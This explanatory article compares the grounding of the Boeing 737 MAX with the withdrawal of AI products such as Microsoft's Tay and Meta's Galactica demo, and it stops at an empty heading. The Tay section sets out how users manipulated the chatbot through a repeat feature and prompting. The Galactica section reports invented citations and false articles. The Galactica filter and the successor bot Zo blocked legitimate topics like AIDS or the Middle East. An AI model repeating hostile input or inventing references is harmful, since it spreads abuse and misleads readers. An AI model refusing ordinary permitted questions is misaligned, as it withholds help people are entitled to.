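# AI product withdrawals and capability pauses compared with the grounding of aircraft

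## What does it mean to ground an aircraft type?

A grounding is an order or decision that stops all aircraft of one type from flying until stated conditions are met. An aircraft type is a certified design, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, and all aircraft built to it share the same essential features. Aviation authorities, the government bodies that certify aircraft and oversee airlines, seldom ground a type. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, it had last grounded a new type in 2013, when batteries caught fire on the Boeing 787, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

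AI companies have also stopped their products, or parts of them, after something went wrong. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 and put limits on Bing Chat in 2023. Meta ended the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, in 2022, and Google stopped its Gemini assistant from making images of people in 2024. In June 2026 a US government order took frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, offline for the first time. As with an airliner, many people depend on copies of a single chatbot design, so a flaw found in one copy may be present in all of them. How far the resemblance goes depends on what a grounding is in law and in practice.

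### Why one flaw stops every copy

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not catch the error, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which concluded a congressional investigation in September 2020. At that point, the fault was confined to one aircraft. The sensor measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and passed it to software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and mounted higher and farther forward, which would otherwise make the control column feel lighter in some extreme manoeuvres than US rules allow. When the angle of attack is high, MCAS moves the horizontal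 stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The design of the 737 MAX meant that a failed sensor could endanger any aircraft in the fleet. According to the FAA's (2020) review, MCAS acted on one sensor's reading although the aircraft carries two. If the pilot countered it with the trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated pushes could leave the crew unable to raise the nose with the control column alone. Checking the fleet for bad sensors would not have removed the danger, because a working sensor could be damaged on its next flight.

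The FAA stated this reasoning in legal terms in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the notice that later ended the grounding. The agency had found an unsafe condition "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The law also requires aircraft of the same type to be built alike. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, wrote to Congress in July 2019 that each aircraft must have every feature of its certified type design, even those that safety does not require.

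A regulator can presume that all aircraft of a type share a flaw, but this depends on the manufacturer having built them to the certified design. The certified design of the 737 MAX included an alert to tell pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. The House Transportation Committee calculated that about 200 of the roughly 250 aircraft delivered by November 2018 were flying without a working alert.

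### Who can stop a type, and by what means

The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, divides the responsibility between countries. The state of design is the country whose authority certified the type, which for Boeing aircraft is the United States. The state of registry is the country where a particular aircraft is registered, so Ethiopia is responsible for Ethiopian Airlines' aircraft. The state of design must give every state of registry the safety information it needs, and each state of registry then makes decisions for its own aircraft. As the FAA acknowledged, this includes deciding whether a grounded type may fly again. Countries can also close their airspace to foreign aircraft of the type. No single authority can ground a type worldwide, so the whole fleet stops only when enough countries act.

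Aviation authorities usually ground an aircraft type through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or stop flying the type. A directive may only alter the flight manual, but it can also amount to a grounding. In January 2024, after a panel covering an unused door opening came off a Boeing 737-9 in flight, the FAA prohibited further flight of the affected aircraft until their operators had inspected and corrected them (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2024).

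US law also lets the FAA issue an order that takes effect at once if the agency's head determines that a safety emergency requires immediate action. The agency must then begin a proceeding to deal with the emergency. The FAA used this power against the 737 MAX in March 2019, probably because a directive like the one issued in 2024 prescribes the repair that ends the ban, and nobody yet had a repair to prescribe.

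### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with the faulty sensor on board and crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people. Indonesian investigators shared flight recorder data with the FAA on 4 November. The agency made a first risk assessment the next day, and on 7 November it issued an emergency airworthiness directive that left the aircraft type in service but required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved on its own.

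The FAA drew confidence from the aircraft's last flight before the accident. The same bad sensor had caused the same problem, and the crew had cut the power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior warning could sort out the failure. But the House Transportation Committee pointed out that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat had told the crew to cut the power. The flight is therefore poor evidence of what two ordinary pilots would do by themselves.

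On 3 December 2018, FAA staff ran a fuller calculation using the agency's standard Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which estimates how many accidents a fleet will suffer if nobody corrects a fault. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake, and that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime. They estimated that there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or roughly one crash every two years, even with the November directive in force. The public learned of the estimate when the House committee released the document on 11 December 2019, as FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported.

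The estimate was probably too low. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years come to one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Between the two accidents, the fleet grew from about 250 aircraft to 387 and accumulated little more than 100 such years, so the chance of a second crash in that period was around one percent on the FAA's figures. A single crash cannot refute such an estimate, but it is consistent with the House Transportation Committee's objection that the assumption about pilots was far too generous. One of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*; the FAA declined to discuss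 the December 2018 calculation with the panel.

The estimate did not lead to a grounding. The FAA expected Boeing to have a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime, while Boeing delivered nearly 150 more. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to committee staff by saying that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them to do certain things. That is hard to dispute as a general principle of aviation, but in this case crews had to identify the right fault while one bad sensor set off several alarms at once. By 2020 the FAA had stopped relying on crews in this way and required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

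### Three days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two accidents to 346.

China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and others had grounded the aircraft by 12 March, and Canada and the European Union also acted before the United States, the state of design. On 11 March the FAA told its foreign counterparts that it had no data on which to draw conclusions. On the evening of 12 March, Elwell said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

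That position lasted less than a day. According to Bahrami's account to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing asked for an urgent call on the morning of 13 March and showed FAA officials the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft. Boeing's investigator in Ethiopia had also found a part of the wing-flap mechanism in the retracted position, and MCAS acts only when the flaps are up. Bahrami told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at 3 p.m. The order covered the 74 aircraft that belonged to US airlines, about a fifth of the world fleet of 387, and any foreign MAX in US territory.

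Whether the FAA waited too long is still in dispute, and two trade publications drew opposite lessons from a later review by the US transport department's inspector general. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that engineers noticed similarities between the crashes and urged an immediate grounding, but senior officials overruled them. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that officials waited for more detailed data and overrode no internal recommendation. Both accounts agree that the leadership chose to wait for flight data. According to HSToday, a homeland-security news site, the inspector general's first recommendation was that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and this may explain why the rest of the dispute is hard to settle.

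### Return to service

Return to service is the authority's decision that a grounded type may fly again once specified conditions are met. The FAA did not have those conditions ready when it issued its grounding order in March 2019. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), provided only that the ban would end when the agency's head determined that the emergency no longer required it. The specific conditions came out of the investigation.

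The FAA and outside reviewers identified seven safety issues. Three concerned MCAS, and Boeing rewrote the software to address them. MCAS now compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and stops at a point where the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The other four issues were the crews' procedures and training, the missing sensor alert, a rare computer failure that could also move the stabilizer, and the calibration of repaired sensors. The computer failure played no part in either crash. The FAA and Boeing found it, along with electrical wiring that ran too close together to meet the rules, because the aircraft was grounded and under examination.

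Boeing then had to show that the changes worked, and the FAA kept the checking in its own hands. (The inspector general noted that it would otherwise have delegated such findings to Boeing's in-house certification unit.) The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives the sequence:

- In December 2019 crews from four airlines took part in tests of pilot workload.
- In the week of 29 June 2020 the FAA and Boeing flew the certification flights.
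- Testing of the software under failure conditions ended on 13 August, and the final audit of how Boeing had developed it on 14 September.
- The public could comment on the design changes until 21 September and on pilot training until 2 November.
- On 30 September the FAA's new head, Steve Dickson, flew the aircraft himself for two hours.

A panel that included experts from NASA and the US Air Force separately reviewed Boeing's proposals. None of them had worked on the original certification. The work took more than 60,000 staff hours by the FAA's count.

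The FAA approved the amended design on 17 November 2020. The next day it rescinded the grounding order, 616 days after issuing it, and issued a new directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which replaced the November 2018 directive. The ban ended for existing US aircraft on 20 November, when the government's official journal published the new directive. Before an existing aircraft could fly again, its owner had to install the new software, make the other mandatory changes and test both sensors, and its pilots had to complete new training. FAA inspectors examined each newly built aircraft in person.

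Other countries made their own decisions, as they had in March 2019. The FAA warned that it could keep a foreign MAX out of US airspace if the aircraft's home authority did not require the amended design or an equally safe alternative.

### Five questions for an AI case

The 737 MAX suggests what to ask when a company or a government stops an AI product.

1. What triggered the decision? A forecast of 15 crashes did not ground the MAX, and neither did the first accident. Evidence that two accidents might share a cause did. In an AI case the trigger may be harm, a test result, a complaint from a regulator or bad press, and these say different things about how serious the flaw was.

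2. Who decided? The answer can be less obvious than the signature. Elwell signed the order, but President Donald Trump announced it, and Reints (2019), in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, described him as reversing the FAA. Boeing says that it recommended the grounding to the FAA that day, according to Business Jet Traveler. With the MD-11 freighter in November 2025, operators parked their aircraft before the FAA ordered them to.

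3. What legal force did it have? Under the FAA's 2019 order an individual or small business that flew a MAX risked a penalty of up to $13,333 per flight, and an airline could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. A company that switches off its own product is bound by nothing of the kind, and can switch it on again when it likes.

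4. What exactly stopped? A MAX already in the air could fly on to its next planned landing. The FAA could also permit flights without passengers, for instance to reach a repair base, and test flights of a new design. The order ended public use of the aircraft and left engineers free to work on it. For AI the equivalent detail is whether the public lost a whole service or one function of it, and whether the developer went on using the system internally.

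5. What had to be shown before return? This includes who checked the evidence, and whether anyone outside the company could see it.

### Terms for stopping an AI product

An AI model is the trained system, and an AI product is a service built on it, such as a chatbot or an app. A company can close a product and keep running the model inside another one, so the flawed part may still be in use after news outlets report that an AI has been "shut down".

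Withdrawal means taking an AI product or model out of use for everyone, temporarily or permanently, as happened to Tay and the Galactica demo. It is the measure closest to a grounding. European product-safety law uses the word more narrowly, to mean keeping goods that are still in the supply chain off the market. A capability pause switches off one function of a product while the rest keeps running, as when Google stopped Gemini from making images of people.

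A restriction, such as the limits on Bing Chat, leaves the product running under tighter limits, such as shorter conversations or fewer users. The closest equivalent in the MAX case is the November 2018 directive, which let the aircraft keep flying but changed what pilots had to do. A rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. In late 2025, for example, airlines reinstalled an earlier version of flight-control software on many Airbus A320-family jets.

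Some writers prefer a single word, "recall", for all of this. A 2023 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* proposes that recalling an AI system means any action that aims to prevent harm by keeping people from using a faulty system, temporarily or permanently. The definition suits software because it does not require a product to be physically returned, and it applies whether the company acts by choice or because an authority forces it to. It is broad enough to cover both a shutdown of a few hours and the permanent end of a product, and the paper even counts the decision of Midjourney, an image generator, to suspend free trials. A grounding would also count as a recall, but the definition does not require anyone to set conditions for the system's return or to check that the developer has met them.

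## Why did Microsoft take Tay offline within a day?

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. Its research arm and Bing search team built the bot to study conversation and gave it the manner of an American teenager. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay learned language from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Microsoft advertised that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. About sixteen hours after launch, Microsoft shut Tay down because users had got it to post racist abuse, praise of Hitler and denial of the Holocaust.

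### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, gives the most detailed timings. Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 a.m. At about 2 p.m. Eastern time, someone posted about the bot on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The thread drew 315 replies, and users filled it with screenshots of what they had made Tay write. Many of their messages to the bot were about Hitler or Gamergate, an online controversy over sexism in video games whose supporters had harassed women in the industry.

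Microsoft tried to fix Tay while it was running by deleting racist tweets and changing how it learned. After users had coaxed Tay into endorsing Gamergate, it began to answer questions on the subject with nearly identical condemnations. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that Tay's team had stepped in. But Tay also insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, when another user prompted it to.

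Just after midnight, Tay's account posted that "humans need sleep now", and a banner on its website said it was going offline for a while, eWeek reported. Neither message mentioned the abuse. By then the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Nobody has published a count of how many were offensive.

### What Tay repeated and what it composed

Tay had a game called "repeat after me", in which it sent back whatever the user typed. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark from the bot. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, but the user then started the repeat game and got the remark. Many of the worst tweets came from this game. Users also sent Tay pictures of Hitler to abuse a feature that circled a face in a photo and added a caption.

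In the repeat game, users wrote the offensive words and Microsoft's account published them. Any website that posts visitors' text unchecked has the same weakness, whether or not it uses machine learning.

Other tweets were answers that no user had dictated. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust happened, it answered that "it was made up". It gave two opposite opinions of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, in one conversation. According to Know Your Meme, Tay also brought up the 4chan users' themes with people who had not mentioned them. This was the more serious failure, because people could receive such replies without trying to provoke them.

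Tay may have assembled even these answers from other people's phrases. NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) described it as designed to pick up and repeat what others were writing online. Microsoft declined to give NPR details of the algorithm, so outsiders could not tell how much Tay had learned from its abusers that day and how much was in its data from the start.

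If the repeat game had been the only problem, Microsoft could have switched off that function and left the rest of Tay running, which would have been a capability pause. Instead it withdrew the entire product, probably because it could not vouch for Tay's other answers either.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's account of the failure changed over two days. On 24 March, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quoted the company's first statement, which presented the tweets as a side effect of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A second statement blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), and called the episode a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. The word "coordinated" fits the 4chan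 thread, but BuzzFeed News described users who found the trick on their own and others who joined in when they saw it work.

Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. He said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this specific attack. The Washington Post noted that he did not say what Microsoft had overlooked. If he meant the repeat game, that would explain many of the worst tweets but not the answers about Gervais and the Holocaust.

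Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and its first, evasive reply to the anti-Semitic bait looks prepared. Some outside observers doubted that it had any real safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016) reports that the computer scientist Kris Hammond thought Microsoft had made no effort to prepare responses to certain words or topics, but that judgment is probably too harsh.

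Lee's account is a weaker answer to the charge that Microsoft should have seen the attack coming. In 2015 the news site Gawker had tricked a Coca-Cola marketing bot into tweeting passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Gadgets 360's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* recounted that a handful of people had also flooded the online game Bot or Not? with racist messages, a problem its maker partly fixed by removing the slurs and changing the game. Lili Cheng, who ran the lab where Microsoft developed Tay, told Bass (2016), in *Clippy’s Back*, "Tay is going to offend somebody." Afterwards she conceded that the team had probably been "overfocused" on technical challenges when much of the problem was social. Lee argued that a company cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, which is true in general, but others had already made this mistake in public.

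It is less clear what would have prevented it. Azeem Azhar, an AI commentator whom Ingram quoted, suggested a list of banned words, a narrower range of replies, or human moderation for the first few days, even if that slowed the bot down. A word list would have caught slurs and mentions of Hitler, but not "it was made up", which is offensive only as an answer to a particular question. Rob Dubbin's Twitter bot, Olivia Taters, kept producing phrases that got around his filters, so he policed it by hand (Boing Boing, 2016), but nobody could have done that for Tay at 100 tweets a minute.

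But Microsoft chose that pace, and it chose to open the bot to everyone on the first day. A slower bot with a few thousand users would have given staff time to read what it wrote and find the gaps in the filters. The teenage persona did not help either. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) notes that another bot maker, Darius Kazemi, deliberately made his bots seem alien because he thought abuse from a humanoid machine hurts people more.

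### Who gave the order

There is no public record of who at Microsoft ordered Tay shut down. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, referred only to the company when he addressed the matter on 30 March. Reporters reported his reason differently. According to *Microsoft’s Future Involves A Lot of Talking* (Vanian, 2016), he said Microsoft "quickly realized that it was not up to the market". Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards* quotes him as saying that Tay was "not up to these marks", meaning his requirements that a bot be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful. The second version makes more sense because he had just listed those principles.

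Cheng probably didn't make the decision. A Fast Company profile described her as waking up to discover that the bot had gone rogue, though that may be a journalist's flourish. If midnight in the published timings means Eastern time, Microsoft switched Tay off at about 9 p.m. at its headquarters near Seattle, before she would have woken the next morning. Lee signed the apology, and a later biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, listed Tay among the projects he was responsible for. He is a plausible candidate, but no source reports that he gave the order.

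Microsoft withdrew Tay because the bot had offended the public and embarrassed the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in his 2019 book that "we had to withdraw Tay from the market", but accounts of the shutdown mention no demand from a regulator, a court or Twitter. The one legal complaint on record concerned the bot's name. Lawyers for the singer Taylor Swift wrote to Smith that "Tay" created a false association with their client, according to GeekWire, which drew on Smith's book. Microsoft's lawyers disagreed.

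### A false restart, and a successor

Lee promised that Tay would come back only when "we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent" that conflicted with the company's principles and values. He named no test for this, and Microsoft alone would judge whether it had met the condition. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX was just as vague at first, but the agency later published its requirements, which Microsoft did not do for Tay.

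Microsoft meant to bring Tay back. Nadella emailed the team the day after the shutdown and told them to "keep pushing", and Bass reported on 30 March that Microsoft planned a new release once it could make Tay safe.

That same day, Tay's account accidentally became public again and began posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016). The bot was replying to itself as well as to other accounts, which may have kept the loop going. It also posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Know Your Meme counted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate on launch day. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* reported that some people who unfollowed the account received even more messages and could stop them only by blocking it. Microsoft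 made the account private and said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing.

The explanation shows that the withdrawal ended public use of Tay while engineers kept running it, much as the FAA allowed test flights of the grounded MAX. But a MAX test flight needed the agency's permission and could not begin by mistake with passengers aboard, whereas it seems that one wrong setting was enough to expose Microsoft's test system to the public.

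Tay never returned. In December 2016 Microsoft released another English-language chatbot, Zo, starting on Kik rather than Twitter. According to GeekWire, the company programmed Zo to avoid politics, race and religion. Zo would not discuss the Middle East even with a user who lived there, according to The Hustle's *Why, though?*, which cited criticism in the business publication Quartz. The restriction was clumsy and did not always work, since Zo once told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent. Because Microsoft launched Zo as a new product, it never had to declare that Tay was fit to use again.

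### Why XiaoIce kept running

Microsoft had been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014. It had some 40 million users by March 2016, according to Bass, and its conversations averaged about 23 exchanges. Lee wrote that Microsoft hoped to repeat this success with Tay, and Smith later called Tay the "American debut of Xiaoice", Gadgets 360 reported. Microsoft left XiaoIce online when it withdrew Tay.

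One explanation for Tay's failure is where it was released. Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, suggested that Chinese censorship may well have protected XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China. Censors delete forbidden messages, and users hold back for fear of losing their accounts. But censorship cannot be the whole explanation. Microsoft also ran a chatbot in Japan, where the internet is much freer, and according to ITPro's *Build 2016*, Nadella noted that it had not met the same malicious pranking. Tay may simply have been unlucky in its audience, an English-speaking public that included 4chan.

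The two bots may also have differed in design. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* reports that XiaoIce's team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material and subjects taboo in China, and calls the lack of similar protection in Tay negligent. Microsoft has not disclosed how much of the underlying system the two bots shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were one "type" in the aviation sense.

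If they were, XiaoIce's clean record would be weak evidence that it was safe. A chatbot that nobody attacks can run for 18 months with a serious weakness, just as a 737 MAX could fly without incident while its sensors worked. Before leaving XiaoIce in service, an aviation authority would have wanted to know whether it would repeat whatever a hostile user typed. Microsoft may have checked this privately, but Lee's post described XiaoIce only as a success that Tay was meant to follow.

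The flaw is best understood as a design that was unsafe in the setting Microsoft chose. Hostile users triggered the failure, but they were a normal part of Twitter in 2016, as bad sensors are a normal part of aviation, and a design has to withstand them. Nadella later came close to this view. Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* reported that he told an audience at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* that Microsoft had to take accountability for Tay and be able to "foresee these attacks".

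## Why did Meta's Galactica demo last three days?

Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, about two days after opening it. Tay had failed six years earlier under attack from hostile users, but many of Galactica's failures came from ordinary questions. Galactica wrote confident scientific prose that was often false, and it cited papers that did not exist. Meta closed only the website, and people could still download the model.

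### How Galactica produced a reference

A language model learns to predict the next piece, or token, of a text. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's Papers with Code team trained one on 106 billion tokens. About 48 million scientific papers supplied 83 percent of them, and most of the rest came from computer code, encyclopedias and scientific databases. The team hoped the model would replace search engines as the way people access the scientific literature. Unlike a search engine, which points to existing documents, Galactica composed answers from patterns in its training text.

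Galactica generated references in the same way. In the training text, the team had put special markers around each citation, which gave the cited paper's title and an author's surname. Where a reference belonged, Galactica generated a title and a surname piece by piece, without looking anything up. The result could be the right paper, the wrong paper or a title that nobody had published.

The team measured how often Galactica cited the right paper. The largest version named the correct paper for 51.9 percent of 644 machine-learning concepts and 69.1 percent of 110 concepts from other fields. When given passages from real papers and asked for the missing reference, it matched the original in 36.6 percent of cases. The best search tool in the comparison matched 8.2 percent, so this was real progress, and some of Galactica's misses may have been reasonable alternatives. Still, a scientist who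 used Galactica to fill in references would have had to check every one.

The advertising for the public demo did not include that advice. The launch post on Twitter, reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, said Galactica "can summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more. Visitors could request an encyclopedia entry, a literature review or a research paper on nearly any subject, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*.

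### False articles on ordinary subjects

Mathematicians were among the first to try the demo. They collected its answers in *Galactica*, a thread that Xu (2022) started on a forum for users of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. When one of them, Johan Commelin, asked about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to verify a difficult proof by computer, Galactica produced an article about an Xbox 360 game whose hero is an alien named Rex.

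Commelin also asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Galactica instead wrote that if an odd prime p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p divides a, b or c. This is a different statement, and it is false. With p = 3, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, the expression equals −6, which 3 divides, but 3 divides none of a, b and c. This error is harder to spot than the video game, and a student could easily have copied the formula.

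The computer scientist Michael Black posted further examples, which Vice summarised in *Facebook Pulls Its New 'AI For Science' Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Some of Galactica's articles credited real researchers with papers and software that did not exist. These references are more harmful than obviously invented ones, because a reader who recognises the researcher's name has a reason to trust them.

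Other users got worse results. Gizmodo listed a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass and false information about Stanford University researchers, and Silicon UK mentioned reports of racist text. In August 2024, Ross Taylor, who led the research, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that many people had been "malicious" in their requests for articles.

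Meta's content filter for the demo also drew complaints. It blocked queries about racism and AIDS and displayed a message saying "keep in mind this is a scientific language model", according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. Vice reported that "queer theory" also returned nothing. All three are subjects of academic research. The filter blocked topics and didn't check whether articles were true, so it stopped legitimate questions about AIDS without preventing the invented references.

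### What the team had disclosed

Taylor and colleagues discussed false output under future work, not in the paper's list of limitations, which covers matters such as gaps in the training data and a bias towards citing popular papers. They wrote that language models need some way to assure users that their output is "correct and factual", and called this critical for any production use. They reported that the largest version of Galactica scored 26 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model's answers are true. This was higher than the 21 percent scored by OPT, an earlier Meta model, but they acknowledged that it was low.

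Facebook's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the model card (a summary that accompanies the downloadable files), warns more bluntly that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", meaning fluent but false output, and that high-quality academic training data does not prevent this. It also cautions against production use without safeguards. The demo carried four disclaimers as well, according to a post by Taylor that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog.

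The paper's results on bias were more encouraging. In one test, where 50 percent means no preference for stereotypes, Galactica scored 60.5 percent, compared with 67.2 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 69.5 for OPT. It also produced less toxic language than the other models when the team had it continue a prompt for 20 tokens. But these tests measure how readily a model shows prejudice without being asked to, so they are a poor guide to what it will write when somebody requests a whole racist article, as visitors to the demo could.

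Meta therefore knew about the main flaw before launch and left users to catch the errors. The FAA had similarly relied on pilots after the first 737 MAX crash. Disclaimers work best for readers who already know the subject, but Meta promised that Galactica would help people with literature they had not read.

### When the demo opened and closed

The demo opened on 15 November 2022 and closed on 17 November, a span of three calendar days. Accounts of how long it lasted differ because some writers count dates and others count hours.

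Twitter posts allow a closer estimate because their ID numbers encode the time of posting. The earliest complaint in Xu's thread, a screenshot sent to Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, with the comment "not sure this is ready yet", was posted at 21:49 UTC on 15 November. Papers with Code announced the closure at 15:05 UTC on 17 November. The demo was therefore public for at least 41 hours and at most about 63, or roughly two days. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay after 16 hours.

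### Four explanations for the closure

Papers with Code gave no reason for the pause in its notice. It thanked people for their feedback, said that it had "paused the demo for now" and added that the models remained available to researchers. When reporters asked for comment, Meta referred them to the notice. The notice included no conditions for reopening the demo, and the pause became permanent.

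A little over two hours after the notice, LeCun said, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He later said that the team had taken the demo down because the "vitriol on Twitter" had left them distraught, Gizmodo reported. He also endorsed a post that blamed the AI critic Gary Marcus for the loss of the demo. A statistics blog at Columbia University correctly replied, in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), that Meta had made the decision, not Marcus. LeCun's charge of misuse also doesn't fit Commelin, who had asked a scientific model about mathematics.

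A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, put more emphasis on protecting people. She said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023) that Meta had closed the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it" and had misjudged what the public would expect of a research project.

Taylor's accounts are the most candid about the launch but give the least information about the closure. In the post that Willison quoted, Taylor wrote that his team of eight had been overstretched and had released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has had no further training to follow instructions or behave well. One purpose of the demo was to collect the questions scientists would ask. Taylor conceded that "we should have known better".

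In the 2024 interview, Taylor told Lambert that the team had also raised the demo's temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. This improved the prose but made the citations worse. A lower setting would probably have produced fewer false references, but the results in the paper suggest that many would have remained. Asked about the launch, Taylor said that he was not sure he could discuss why the demo came down, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons". Nobody has published those reasons. Public criticism evidently mattered, but it is unknown whether the order came from the team, Meta's lawyers or senior management.

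### The website closed but the model stayed available

Galactica had open weights, meaning Meta had published its trained parameters for download. The launch post invited people to "explore and get weights", and Weights & Biases' *Galactica* noted that day that anyone could run the model on their own hardware. Meta released five versions, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, under a licence that forbids commercial use. The files were on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Papers with Code's *API for the GALACTICA model* let a programmer load a version with two lines of code.

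The notice's phrase "available for researchers" caused some confusion. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) took it to mean that researchers now had to contact Meta for access. But anyone could still download the model's files, as Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. On 18 November, a Hugging Face employee switched off a box that let visitors try the model in a browser, according to the edit history of Facebook's (2022) page for the largest version. The entry gives no reason, and the files stayed up.

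They were still there in late July 2026, when Facebook's page for the largest version showed 701 downloads in the previous month. Other groups have built on the model, including OSU NLP Group, whose *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B* adapts a mid-sized version for chemistry.

Meta withdrew the product but left the model available to download, which reduced some risks more than others. Closing the website removed most of the risk that a student or a journalist would mistake an invented article for a real one. Few such people would install the software, and the largest version needs a server with data-centre chips. But some critics feared an era of "deep scientific fakes", a phrase quoted in AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. Someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk could keep doing so with a downloaded copy, probably without the demo's content filter.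 Meta could not have recalled the copies people already had, but it could have stopped offering new ones and chose not to.

Keeping the files available also had a benefit, because outside researchers could check the paper's results and study why the model invented references.

### Was the closure an overreaction?

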